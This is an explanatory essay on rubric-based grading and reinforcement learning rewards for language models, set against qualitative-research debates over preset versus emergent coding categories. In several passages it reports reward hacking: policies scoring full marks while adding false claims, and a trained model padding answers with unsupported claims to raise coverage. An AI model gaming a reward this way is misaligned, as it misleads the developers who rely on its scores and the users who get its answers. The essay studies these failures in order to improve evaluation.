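# Rubric-based evaluation and rewards for language models: fixed criteria and what they miss

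## How a rubric grades and trains a language model

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where one for an essay might give some points for a clear thesis and some for the use of evidence. In the past few years, developers of large language models have adopted them, first to grade what a model writes and then to train the model by turning the grade into a reward. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, name four properties that distinguish a rubric from a general impression of quality: its criteria are explicit, structured and distinct from one another, and different graders can check each one and reach the same answer.

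Each item in a rubric is a criterion, a property that the response should or should not have. Its weight is the number of points it carries, which is negative if the property is a fault. The judge is the person or model that decides whether the response meets each criterion. In training, the judge is nearly always a language model. The policy is the model being trained, which writes the responses. The rubric is normally fixed before the policy writes anything, so every response to a prompt is graded on the same criteria and earns no points for qualities the rubric omits.

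Mathematics and programming tasks mostly don't need rubrics, because a final answer can be compared with a known solution and a program can be run against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Medical questions, requests for advice and research summaries have no such check. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes these open-ended tasks by three features: no automatic check of overall quality exists, a response has to satisfy several requirements at once, and many different responses would be good. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a production model, describes using simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify.

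The older method for hard-to-verify tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need a great many comparisons. They place rubrics between these reward models and answer keys. They treat an answer key as a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the correct answer", and use longer rubrics for questions where correctness has several parts.

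### Grading one response

Take an invented prompt. A user who is on a blood thinner asks whether it is all right to take ibuprofen for a sore back. The rubric for this prompt has four criteria:

- +5: names the raised risk of bleeding
- +3: advises asking a pharmacist or doctor
- +2: names an alternative painkiller
- −4: recommends a dose of ibuprofen regardless

The judge reads the prompt and the response and returns a yes or no on each criterion, which the formula records as g = 1 or g = 0. On the last criterion a yes is bad news. A common way to turn the verdicts into one number, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, gives credit for virtues present and for faults avoided:

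R = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / sum of |w| over all criteria

Here w is a criterion's weight and |w| is its absolute value. Suppose the response warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol, doesn't recommend a dose of ibuprofen, and never mentions a pharmacist or doctor. It earns 5 + 2 points for the warning and the suggestion, and 4 for not recommending a dose of ibuprofen, out of a possible 14. So R = 11/14 ≈ 0.79.

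*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that subtracts points for faults instead of awarding points for their absence, and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. The same response then scores 7/10 = 0.70. A blank reply scores 4/14 = 0.29 under R because it recommends no dose, but zero under the variant. The variant can also give negative scores, such as −0.40 for a reply that recommends a dose and does nothing else. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, works this way with weights between −10 and 10. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can keep its negative score, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

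The two formulas always rank the responses to any one prompt in the same order. If P is the total of the positive weights (10 here), N is the total size of the negative ones (4 here) and S is the variant's score, then R = (P·S + N)/(P + N), which increases linearly with S. The formulas can rank differently when scores are averaged over prompts whose rubrics have different shares of negative weight.

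Some schemes are simpler, such as the equal weights in *RubricArmor* (2026), and some are looser, such as *DR Tulu* (2025), which lets the judge award half marks. Any scheme that ends in one number loses some detail. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that when points are simply added, quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. In the ibuprofen rubric, a response that gives only the bleeding warning scores 5, and so does one that omits the warning but sends the user to a pharmacist and names an alternative (3 + 2).

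Suppose a response meets every criterion in the rubric by warning about bleeding, sending the user to a pharmacist, suggesting paracetamol and recommending no dose. It also states that ibuprofen leaves the body within twenty minutes, so any danger passes quickly. That is false (the drug takes hours to clear) and it undercuts the warning. But no criterion covers general accuracy, so a judge that applies the rubric correctly can't deduct points for the error. The response scores 14/14 under R and 10/10 under the variant, which is 1.0 in both cases.

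### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earned a high reward. In the training loop of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and an algorithm used the scores to update the policy's parameters. The judge is a model because a single pass through their medical dataset of about 20,000 prompts would mean grading some 320,000 responses.

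The algorithm in this loop, and in most work on rubric rewards, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares each response with the others written for the same prompt. As Zhang and colleagues lay it out, the algorithm takes a response's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero). The result is the response's advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. With four invented responses to the ibuprofen question, the arithmetic comes out like this:

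| Response | R | Variant | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three positive criteria, no dose, adds the false claim | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.22 |
| Bleeding risk and alternative, no dose | 0.79 | 0.70 | +0.56 |
| Pharmacist only, no dose | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Alternative only, then recommends a dose | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.44 |

Both formulas give the same advantages, because subtracting the average and dividing by the spread removes the difference between the formulas. A criterion that all four responses met would also have no effect on the advantages, since it would raise every score equally.

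Training reinforces the response with the false claim most strongly. GRPO applies one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, without linking particular words to particular criteria, so the sentence about twenty minutes becomes more likely along with the warning about bleeding. If another response had met the same criteria without the false claim, training would have reinforced it equally.

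The rubric score is called a proxy reward because training maximizes it as a stand-in for the quality that the developers want. Mahmoud and colleagues write that rubric-based rewards "remain proxy objectives", and they distinguish two ways the score can fail to match that quality. One is an error by the judge, which may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet. The other is a gap in the rubric, as in the ibuprofen case, where correct verdicts on every criterion still produce the wrong grade.

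How much the judge contributes depends a good deal on which model it is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical prompts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1 percent of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9 percent. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell to 75.8 percent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats this dependence on the judge as a necessary drawback of extending reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

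The gap in the rubric from the ibuprofen example has a real counterpart. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics that listed the information a good long answer should cover, and trained the small model Qwen3-4B with several rewards. When the rubric was the only reward, the coverage score rose from 0.459 to 0.546, while the share of answers free of unsupported or contradictory sentences fell from 0.214 to 0.097. The answers also grew from an average of 16 factual claims to 36. The reward did not penalize false claims, and making more claims gave the model more chances to cover a listed point.

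The rubric format itself should not take all the blame, because a reward without a rubric had an omission too. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues tried a reward that checked only whether claims had support. Fully supported answers rose to 0.412, but coverage dropped to 0.334, because the reward ignored completeness and the safest way to avoid an unsupported claim is to say less. A mixture of support, coverage and a small term for relevance brought both measures above the untrained model, at 0.273 and 0.499. How much an omission matters also depends on the task, since the rubric-only model won the most comparisons in creative writing despite its unsupported claims.

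### Measuring a model and shaping one

The same rubric can be used to measure a model or to train it. To measure a finished model, a developer can run it through a benchmark such as HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Medmarks* (2026). In training, the developer uses the score to change the model.

The difference between grading and training matters for any quality the rubric leaves out. If a developer uses the rubric to grade a model that never trained on it, the grade is incomplete, but the model's habits on the unlisted quality do not change. If the developer trains the model on the rubric, the model changes in whatever direction raises the score, and the unlisted quality may change too. It may improve if it tends to accompany the listed qualities, or it may get worse, as factual support did for Wang and colleagues. A rubric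 that ranked existing models sensibly could therefore still be a poor thing to train on.

*Autorubric* (2026) shows how little work it takes to go from grading with a rubric to training with one. The framework grades responses criterion by criterion, and one experiment uses those grades as the reward in a training run. The experimenters had 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, and trained on about four fifths of the prompts. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. On the 81 prompts held back from training, the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is probably a little inflated, because the experimenters used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints. The rubric score is also a proxy for quality, and the test used the same kind of rubric that supplied the reward. The experiment shows that training can raise a rubric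 score cheaply, but determining whether readers would find the responses better takes a judgment from outside the rubric.

### From a constitution to a rubric for every prompt

Training a model against written standards is older than the current rubrics. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 general principles about avoiding harm, which they called a constitution. For each pair of responses, they drew one principle at random and asked a model which response fit it better. One principle began, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" They trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward. The method had no weights or checklist, and the principles were the same whatever the user had asked.

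Bai and colleagues put the standard into sixteen sentences partly so that people could read it. Human feedback typically meant tens of thousands of labels, and they argued that nobody can grasp what so many labels add up to, even when developers publish them. The reward was still a proxy, however, and when training ran too long, the model became overly harsh or attached stock phrases to its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

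Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the development since then from constitutions, whose criteria are set before any prompt arrives, to rubrics written for a single prompt. Between the two they mention Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that combined short written rules directly into a reward for safe behavior. By 2025 Gunjal and colleagues were using a language model and a reference answer to generate a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A generic list used for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", did worse because it missed what particular prompts called for.

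Large production models also train on rubrics. For hard-to-verify tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* uses rubric-guided data instead of a conventional reward model trained on human ratings. The policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and write at the same time.

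## Codes fixed in advance and categories drawn from the data

Rubric writers normally set their criteria before the policy generates any output. Qualitative researchers, who study non-numerical material such as interviews and field notes, have argued since the 1960s about whether to set categories that early. Their argument is about coding, the practice of attaching short labels, called codes, to passages of text so that a researcher can find and compare passages about the same thing.

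### One sentence coded twice

In *Grounded Theory Research*, Corbin and Strauss (1990) give an example of what someone living with an illness might tell an interviewer: "Each day I spread my activities over the morning, resting between shaving and bathing."

Suppose the researcher starts with four codes: symptoms, medication, help from family, and use of health services. These are a priori codes, categories fixed before anyone reads the data. The sentence mentions no drug, relative or clinic. A coder who has to choose will probably code it as "symptoms", because the resting implies fatigue, but a stricter coder will leave it uncoded.

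In open coding, the researcher reads closely and labels whatever stands out, without a preset list. Corbin and Strauss, for example, label one sentence "pacing" and give the same label to later passages that resemble it. After adding other labels, such as "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet", they see that all of them describe things people do to keep an illness under control, and group them as "Self Strategies for Controlling Illness". This is an emergent category, which a researcher forms while reading because the data seem to require it.

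The coder who chose "symptoms" described something the patient does as something that happens to the patient. Researchers in this tradition call this "forcing", which means fitting data into categories that were chosen in advance and do not suit the data.

Open coding doesn't give every researcher the same codes, however. Saldaña (2014), in *Coding and Analysis Strategies*, openly codes an interview about a man's spending during a recession, attaches labels like "buying bargains" and "thinking twice", and sorts them into three categories. Saldaña adds that other researchers might code the same interview completely differently.

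The word "coding" comes from work with preset lists. In the 2007 handbook chapter *The Development of Categories*, Kelle traces it to quantitative studies in which a researcher might mark each paragraph of a newspaper as approving or disapproving of a government's action and then count the marks. In 1960 the sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer borrowed the word for field notes. They kept the predefined codes but used them to gather every passage on a topic instead of counting. Rubric grading is closer to the newspaper study, since the judge checks each item on a preset list and a formula adds up the verdicts.

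### The case against fixing theories first

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss gave up predefined codes in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). They were attacking their field's standard procedure, in which a researcher states a precise hypothesis and then collects data to test it. Kelle (2005) recounts their complaint in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*. They thought sociology put too much effort into verifying theories and too little into first discovering which concepts matter in the area under study, with a few "theoretical capitalists" supplying the ideas and everyone else testing them.

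The complaint is persuasive because researchers testing a hypothesis examine only the concepts in it. If those concepts are the wrong ones for a particular hospital or street gang, even a careful test will answer a question that doesn't matter there. Glaser and Strauss proposed building theory from the data, since then "one can be relatively sure that the theory will fit and work". They advised researchers to begin by ignoring the literature on their subject, to avoid borrowing its categories.

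Their best-known example is a study of nurses' remarks about dying patients on hospital wards. Glaser (1965) describes it in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, which became a chapter of the 1967 book. The two coded each incident into as many categories as it fit and compared it with earlier incidents in the same category. When ideas began to accumulate, they stopped coding and wrote them down.

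Nurses' remarks like "He was so young" and "She had a full life" led to a category called "social loss", meaning how great a loss the nurse thought the death would be to the patient's family, occupation or society. More comparison showed that patients whose deaths seemed a greater loss tended to get more care. Nurses gave age the most weight and changed their estimates as they learned about a patient's education or family. A coding scheme based on official nursing standards would probably have missed this, because no official standard tells nurses to give more attention to people whose deaths would be a greater loss.

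Glaser contrasts this way of working with coding for "crude proofs", which only records whether an incident shows the few properties that the researcher is counting. He acknowledges that his method does not guarantee that two analysts will get the same results from the same data. It suggests theories, and he leaves testing them to later, more rigorous methods.

The 1967 book warns against preconceived theory, but it also says that a researcher "does not approach reality as a tabula rasa" and needs "theoretical sensitivity", the ability to see what is relevant in the data. This ability comes partly from knowing existing theories, yet the book gives little practical advice on using them without forcing them on the data. Glaser and Strauss later filled this gap in different ways and fell out over it.

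### The coding paradigm and the charge of forcing

Strauss had noticed that beginners tended to summarize a passage instead of finding a category for it. In *Basics of Qualitative Research* (1990), he and the nursing researcher Juliet Corbin offered help in the form of a "coding paradigm", a fixed set of headings to use with any subject. For each important category, the researcher looks for:

- the phenomenon that people are responding to
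- its causes
- its context
- other conditions that influence it
- the strategies people use to deal with it
- the consequences

Kelle explains that in a study of chronic pain, this would mean finding the situations typical of patients' lives and the ways they manage pain, then working out which patients use which ways under which conditions. The researcher sets the headings in advance and fills them in from the interviews.

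To guard against forcing, Corbin and Strauss treated every concept as provisional, whether the researcher brought it along or found it in the data. The researcher could keep a concept, however attractive, only if it turned up repeatedly or was noticeably absent where one would expect it.

In 1992 Glaser published a polemical book accusing Strauss and Corbin of forcing categories on the data. He insisted that a researcher should enter the field without even a precise research question. His worry is understandable, because an analyst who always looks for causes, strategies and consequences will usually find some, whether or not they matter most to the people in the study.

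Glaser was still making this case twelve years later in *Remodeling Grounded Theory* (Glaser and Holton, 2004), which describes a doctoral student who wanted to study how social workers put their practice in context. The student wrote to Glaser that the main concerns of social workers in private practice were of no interest. Glaser considered this forcing, because the student's professional interest had settled the topic before the social workers could show what concerned them. Under his guidance, the student let the topic emerge and wrote what he calls an "amazingly good" dissertation. In Glaser's view, then, even a research question can be a preset category. The story is weak evidence for his approach, because he both advised the student and judged the result, and nobody knows how the original project would have turned out.

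Seidel and Urquhart (2013), in *On Emergence and Forcing in Information Systems Grounded Theory Studies*, observe that the debate had gone on without empirical evidence that the paradigm leads to forcing. They examined studies in leading information systems journals that had used Strauss and Corbin's procedures, and found that the researchers used them deliberately and flexibly. This is somewhat reassuring, but leading journals presumably reject the clumsiest work, and a researcher can apply a framework deliberately and still miss what lies outside it.

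### Kelle's reply to Glaser

Kelle, a German specialist in social research methods, thinks Glaser found a real weakness in the paradigm but greatly exaggerated it. He first replies that no one can read without preconceptions, because what people observe depends on the concepts they already have. A researcher who could drop them all would see only a jumble, with no meaningful events to describe. Francis Bacon and other early empiricists hoped to clear the mind before looking at the facts, but philosophers of science gave up that hope long ago.

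In 1978 Glaser himself published a long list of "coding families", groups of general terms such as causes, contexts and consequences, for analysts to keep at hand. On Kelle's reading, both sides therefore used prior concepts. Strauss and Corbin recommended one explicit framework, while Glaser wanted analysts to choose from a large stock of concepts as they went along.

Kelle also describes a group of junior researchers who took the advice about preconceptions literally and tried to read their interviews without any. They were so afraid of imposing a structure that they treated every word as significant. They coded and discussed every marginal incident, ended up with more material than they could handle, and came to him for help. Kelle accepts that Glaser and Strauss never intended this. Still, a beginner told to distrust prior knowledge has little basis for deciding what to leave out.

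Kelle's most serious objection is that claiming categories emerge from the data can shield findings from criticism. Glaser had written that grounded theory deals with what is actually there and "therefore needs no test", as though a researcher who followed the method could never be wrong. The same observations usually fit several explanations, and an analyst who says that a category emerged may not have noticed a favorite concept shaping it. Kelle concludes that researchers need to test their categories, wherever they came from.

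Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed the widely used method of thematic analysis, object to the word "emerge" for a related reason. The last item in their 2006 checklist for good work, as reproduced in *A 15-Point Checklist Criteria for Good Thematic Analysis Process*, is that the researcher should be presented as active, because "themes do not just 'emerge'". On this view, the analyst makes a theme by deciding that certain passages belong together and that the connection is worth reporting. The analyst must then defend the theme by arguing that it is a good way to understand the material, rather than by pointing to where it came from. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, distinguish their own open, reflexive way of coding from approaches that use a codebook, so their objection doesn't support preset lists.

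Kelle's point that everyone brings prior concepts to a text is also a weak argument for preset lists, because it doesn't show that writing down four concepts and ignoring the rest is harmless. A reader with many prior ideas can still notice something odd in the sentence about shaving and bathing, but a coder limited to four categories has nowhere to record it. Kelle accepts much of this. He distinguishes an open mind from an empty head, and he admits that the coding paradigm, which focuses on what individuals do, can draw attention away from larger social systems. Researchers still have to work out how to add a new category and which concepts they can safely fix beforehand.

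### How a surprise leads to a new category

For the first problem, Kelle turns to abduction, a form of reasoning that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and induction generalizes from many cases to a rule. Abduction starts from a fact that the reasoner did not expect and looks for something that would explain it. Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, set out Peirce's version, which runs as follows:

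1. The surprising fact C is observed.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

One of Glaser's hospital cases fits the pattern, although he does not use the term. He and Strauss had found that nurses based their estimates of social loss on age. Then they came across a dying woman of 85 whose death the nurses, surprisingly, regarded as a great loss. The nurses spoke of her "wonderful personality", so their reaction would be no surprise if personality could outweigh age in their estimates. There was therefore reason to suspect that it could, and to look for the same effect in other patients.

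The conclusion is only a suspicion. Other explanations might have fit the nurses' reaction as well, and Peirce never found a satisfactory way of choosing among them. Kelle therefore insists on testing the conclusion afterward. But abduction can supply a new category, which Timmermans and Tavory argue induction cannot do because it only groups cases under existing ones.

Timmermans and Tavory also point out that surprise depends on expectation. The 85-year-old stood out because the researchers already had a rule about age. Someone without such a rule would have recorded the remark about this patient as routine. Prior concepts therefore help researchers make discoveries, as long as they are free to revise those concepts. Timmermans and Tavory recommend knowing many theories without committing to any of them.

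### Which concepts can safely be fixed

Kelle answers the second problem with the idea of empirical content, which comes from the philosophy of science. A statement has high empirical content if it rules out a lot, so that observations could easily show it to be false. One of his examples is the claim that young adults from middle-class homes are more likely to attend university than those from working-class homes. A researcher can test this by defining each term and counting people. By contrast, the statement that a social role defines the behavior expected of someone in a given position has almost no empirical content, because it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it.

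Low empirical content is a defect when testing a theory, but Kelle argues that it is an advantage when exploring unfamiliar material, because a concept that rules out little can accommodate whatever the researcher finds. Researchers can therefore fix such concepts before they read, with little risk of forcing them on the data. His test is whether a category excludes interesting phenomena from the analysis. "Young adults", if it means people aged 18 to 25, excludes everyone older, while "identity" excludes very little. In a study of young people in care homes, a researcher might start with "identity", look at how they keep a sense of who they are, and find the answer in the interviews. Everyday topics like "school", "work" and "family" can be used the same way.

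Kelle's broad concepts are what the American sociologist Herbert Blumer had called sensitizing concepts. Blumer's 1954 article *What Is Wrong with Social Theory* contrasts them with definitive concepts, which have clear defining features that identify each instance. Sensitizing concepts "merely suggest directions along which to look". Blumer thought social research needed them because the things it studies take a different form in each case. Assimilation into a new country looks different for a rabbi from Poland than for a peasant from Mexico. A researcher has to study each person's situation to see what form assimilation takes, and a fixed list of signs would miss much of it.

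Blumer blamed the weakness of social theory on concepts so vague that nobody could tell which cases they covered. He wrote that the "great vice" in using sensitizing concepts is to take them for granted, so that they turn into stereotypes for arranging cases. He proposed studying varied cases closely, revising the concept where it didn't fit, and explaining it to others through well-chosen examples.

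Kelle acknowledges that his test has several limits too. Even a broad concept can favor one kind of explanation. For example, a researcher who looks everywhere for costs and benefits may largely ignore anything else. Very general concepts also give beginners little help in deciding what is worth noticing. A specific concept sometimes works better. Arlie Hochschild developed the idea of "emotional labor" to describe how flight attendants deal with passengers, and Kelle suggests that it could help explain the care of frail elderly people, although it doesn't apply to every social interaction. He recommends trying competing frameworks on the same data and looking for things that none of the categories cover.

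Template analysis is a practical compromise in which the researcher starts with a few a priori themes and changes them during the reading. The University of Huddersfield's guide to the method, *Defining themes and codes*, describes a study of doctors' and nurses' experiences with a framework for palliative care. The framework listed seven issues for practitioners to address, and the researchers began with those as their main themes. By the end, they had moved two of the seven, along with other material, under a new main theme. The guide recommends a priori themes mainly because they speed up the early coding. It warns that they can lead a researcher to overlook whatever doesn't fit, and advises using few of them and treating each as tentative.

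### Carrying the argument over to rubrics

None of these researchers was writing about language models, so each step of the argument needs checking before it can apply to rubrics.

Glaser and Strauss's central premise, that people who fix categories early can include only what they expect, applies well to rubrics. Whoever wrote the ibuprofen rubric, for example, had not foreseen the false claim about how quickly the drug leaves the body. A rubric writer does have an advantage over a sociologist entering a hospital ward, because the writer can read the prompt, and often a good reference answer, in advance. The writer can therefore predict much of what a response should contain, but it is harder to predict what else it might contain.

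Kelle's premise about prior concepts also applies here, and it suggests that dropping the rubric does not remove the bias. A judge that gives one overall verdict on a response still has standards, even though nobody has written them down. If it favors long answers, for example, length is one of its criteria. A written rubric at least lets readers see the criteria and object to them.

His point about shielding applies to both kinds of grading. A bare verdict that one response is better gives a critic little to dispute, and a score of 14 out of 14 can discourage criticism because it looks like the result of a complete inspection. Blumer saw a similar problem in defining intelligence as the score on an intelligence test. That definition is precise, but it leaves out people's ability to invent things or solve business problems. If "intelligence" is supposed to include those abilities, the test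 procedure alone doesn't establish that the score reflects them. A developer who treats the rubric score as the definition of quality has the same difficulty.

The overwhelmed beginners' experience applies only partly to language models, which can label every feature of a response without getting tired. But someone still has to decide which labels matter and how much, and scores are hard to compare if the labels differ from one response to the next.

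Abduction requires a person or procedure with the authority to change the list of codes or criteria. Template analysis gives the researcher that authority from the start, but in a standard rubric loop nobody has it during grading. The judge has nowhere to record that a response with full marks contains something alarming. A developer can fill this gap by reading some of the highest-scoring responses. The developer might be surprised that a top answer seems unsafe, suspect that the rubric lacks a criterion on accuracy, and check whether other responses have the same fault.

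Kelle's test is harder to transfer, as two possible criteria show. Suppose a parent writes that a four-year-old has a fever and had some cold medicine an hour ago, and asks how much paracetamol to give. One criterion could be "states the dose by weight", and the other could be "suits this person's situation".

Suppose one response gives the correct dose per kilogram but ignores the cold medicine. Another gives no dose yet and tells the parent to check whether the cold medicine already contains paracetamol, as some do. The second response is safer, but it fails "states the dose by weight", while the first passes. This narrow criterion fails Kelle's test because it excludes the most important fact in the case. The criterion "suits this person's situation" can cover the cold medicine and whatever the next parent mentions. It works like one of Blumer's sensitizing concepts, since what suits a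 person differs from case to case.

The broader criterion leaves more to the judge. Applying "states the dose by weight" only requires finding an amount per kilogram, while applying "suits this person's situation" requires noticing the cold medicine, knowing what such medicines may contain, and deciding that this matters more than a missing dose. A weaker judge might pass the first response because it mentions that the child is four. It might even pass nearly everything that sounds considerate, which would be the great vice Blumer described. The rubric's author could add examples of replies that do and don't suit the person asking, as Blumer advised. Each example makes the judge's task easier, but the judge may then look mainly for similar cases.

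This problem hardly arises in Kelle's own setting. An analyst can use "identity" to decide where to look, then describe what is there at any length. A rubric criterion has to produce a verdict, so it can't be as empty as Kelle's best concepts. A criterion that every response met would have no effect on training. A useful broad criterion has to rule out some responses without specifying in advance which features rule them out. Kelle's test therefore works better for rubrics if it measures how much a criterion settles before anyone has seen the response.

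### Where the analogy breaks

Omissions have different consequences in a codebook, which describes data, than in a rubric, which evaluates responses. If the codebook for a study of living with illness has no code for pacing, the published account has a gap, but nobody has judged pacing worthless, and another researcher can go back to the transcripts. If a rubric has no criterion for accuracy, a response with a false claim gets the same score as an accurate one, and the developer may act on that score.

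This difference also limits what a rubric can take from the data. Reading responses can reveal a quality that the rubric's author overlooked, but it can't settle how to score that quality. Suppose a researcher uses open coding on a thousand responses and finds that many of them flatter the user. That finding justifies "flattery" as a descriptive category. To make it a criterion, someone also has to decide whether flattery should earn or lose points, and how many. That decision needs other grounds, such as what helps users.

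The other difference arises after the categories are in place. An interviewee may guess what an interviewer hopes to hear, but coding a finished transcript doesn't change its text. A researcher who has checked a set of codes against the transcripts can therefore rely on that check for as long as they study those transcripts. A policy in training, however, keeps producing new text, and the rubric score influences what it produces. A criterion that fit the policy's early responses may fit later ones badly, so the search for things that no category covers has to continue through training.

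Broad criteria can have this problem too. If the judge tends to accept a phrase like "given your situation" as a sign that a reply suits the person, training will make the phrase more common, whether or not the advice accounts for the cold medicine.

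## What fixed criteria gain in agreement and comparability

A developer comparing two models wants the higher score to come from better responses, not a more lenient judge. Fixing the criteria before anyone reads the responses means that every judge answers the same questions about every model. Research in psychology, education and AI has mostly contradicted the belief, often held by experts, that they judge better without fixed criteria.

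### Agreement beyond chance

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality that people take it to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. If a rubric for medical advice had the single criterion "contains more than 200 words", judges who counted correctly would always agree, but the score would have almost nothing to do with the quality of the advice. But poor reliability limits validity. If one judge gives a response 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, at least one of them is wrong about its quality, and a developer who uses only one of them won't know whether that judge is wrong.

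Percentage agreement is the simplest measure of reliability, but it can flatter the judges. Suppose two judges check 100 responses against the criterion "names the raised risk of bleeding", with these results:

| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 85 | 5 |
| Judge A: not met | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 responses out of 100. But each says "met" 90 percent of the time, so they would often agree even if neither read a word. Two judges who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "met" on 81 percent of responses (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "not met" on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

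kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table, each judge found ten responses that lacked the warning, but they agreed on only five of these, so the kappa of 0.44 is more informative than the 90 percent agreement. If each judge had said "met" half the time, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

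The same thing happens with real data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded answers from several small models. When nearly all of a model's answers were wrong, the physicians' raw agreement was high but their chance-corrected agreement was lower. The paper advises against summarizing agreement with any single statistic. That seems right, since a low kappa can result from careless judging or from too few cases on which the judges could have disagreed.

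### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence for fixed procedures comes from research on prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of making a prediction from a file of facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the case informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure combines the facts.

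Paul Meehl had started the controversy with a short book in 1954. He reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of studies of health and behavior, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average than expert judgment. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally accurate. The average gain is modest, but a formula costs far less than an expert, so it is the better choice even when it is only as accurate.

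In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the formulas' success didn't depend entirely on statisticians fitting the weights to large samples. He studied what he called improper linear models, which add up the same facts with equal weights, or even with random weights with the correct sign. These often beat the experts too. In one case, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. An equally weighted sum of test score, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated 0.48 with those faculty ratings.

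Dawes's explanation was that people know which facts matter, and in which direction, but combine them poorly. An expert may give an applicant's grades a lot of weight one day and little the next, while a formula gives them the same weight every time.

Rubric grading divides the work this way, with the judge looking for each property and the formula combining the results. Dawes's result is also reassuring about weights that nobody derived from data, like the 5, 3 and 2 in the ibuprofen rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar when they removed the importance labels from their medical rubrics. The trained model scored 38.8 percent on held-out conversations without the labels and 37.2 percent with them. Rough weights won't always be adequate, since minor virtues can outweigh a dangerous fault in a sum.

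The comparison is imperfect, however, because rubric grading requires judgment before a formula can be applied. An applicant's test score is already on file, but somebody has to decide whether a response "names the raised risk of bleeding", and two readers may disagree. The prediction studies support using a formula after those verdicts have been made, but whether judges agree on the verdicts has to be tested in studies of grading.

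### Rubrics in the classroom

For decades, teachers have measured whether rubrics help graders agree. According to Rezaei and Lovorn, rubrics for student writing grew out of general dissatisfaction with how teachers graded essays. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the topic and come with sample work or training for the graders, but that they do not make judgments valid by themselves. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also finds that graders who use a rubric tend to interpret student work in relatively similar ways, and that research needs to pay more attention to validity.

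*Rubric vs. numeric rating scale* had the same four evaluators grade dental students' root canal treatments with both a rubric and a plain numeric scale. Their agreement on the overall score was substantial with the rubric and moderate with the numeric scale. The rubric helped most on the technical steps, such as shaping the canal, where agreement rose from fair to substantial. On the presentation and content of the students' portfolios, agreement was no better than fair with either method. Rubrics seem to help most where graders can point to the same feature of the work, and a portfolio's presentation may be too much a matter of taste for a written description to bring graders into agreement.

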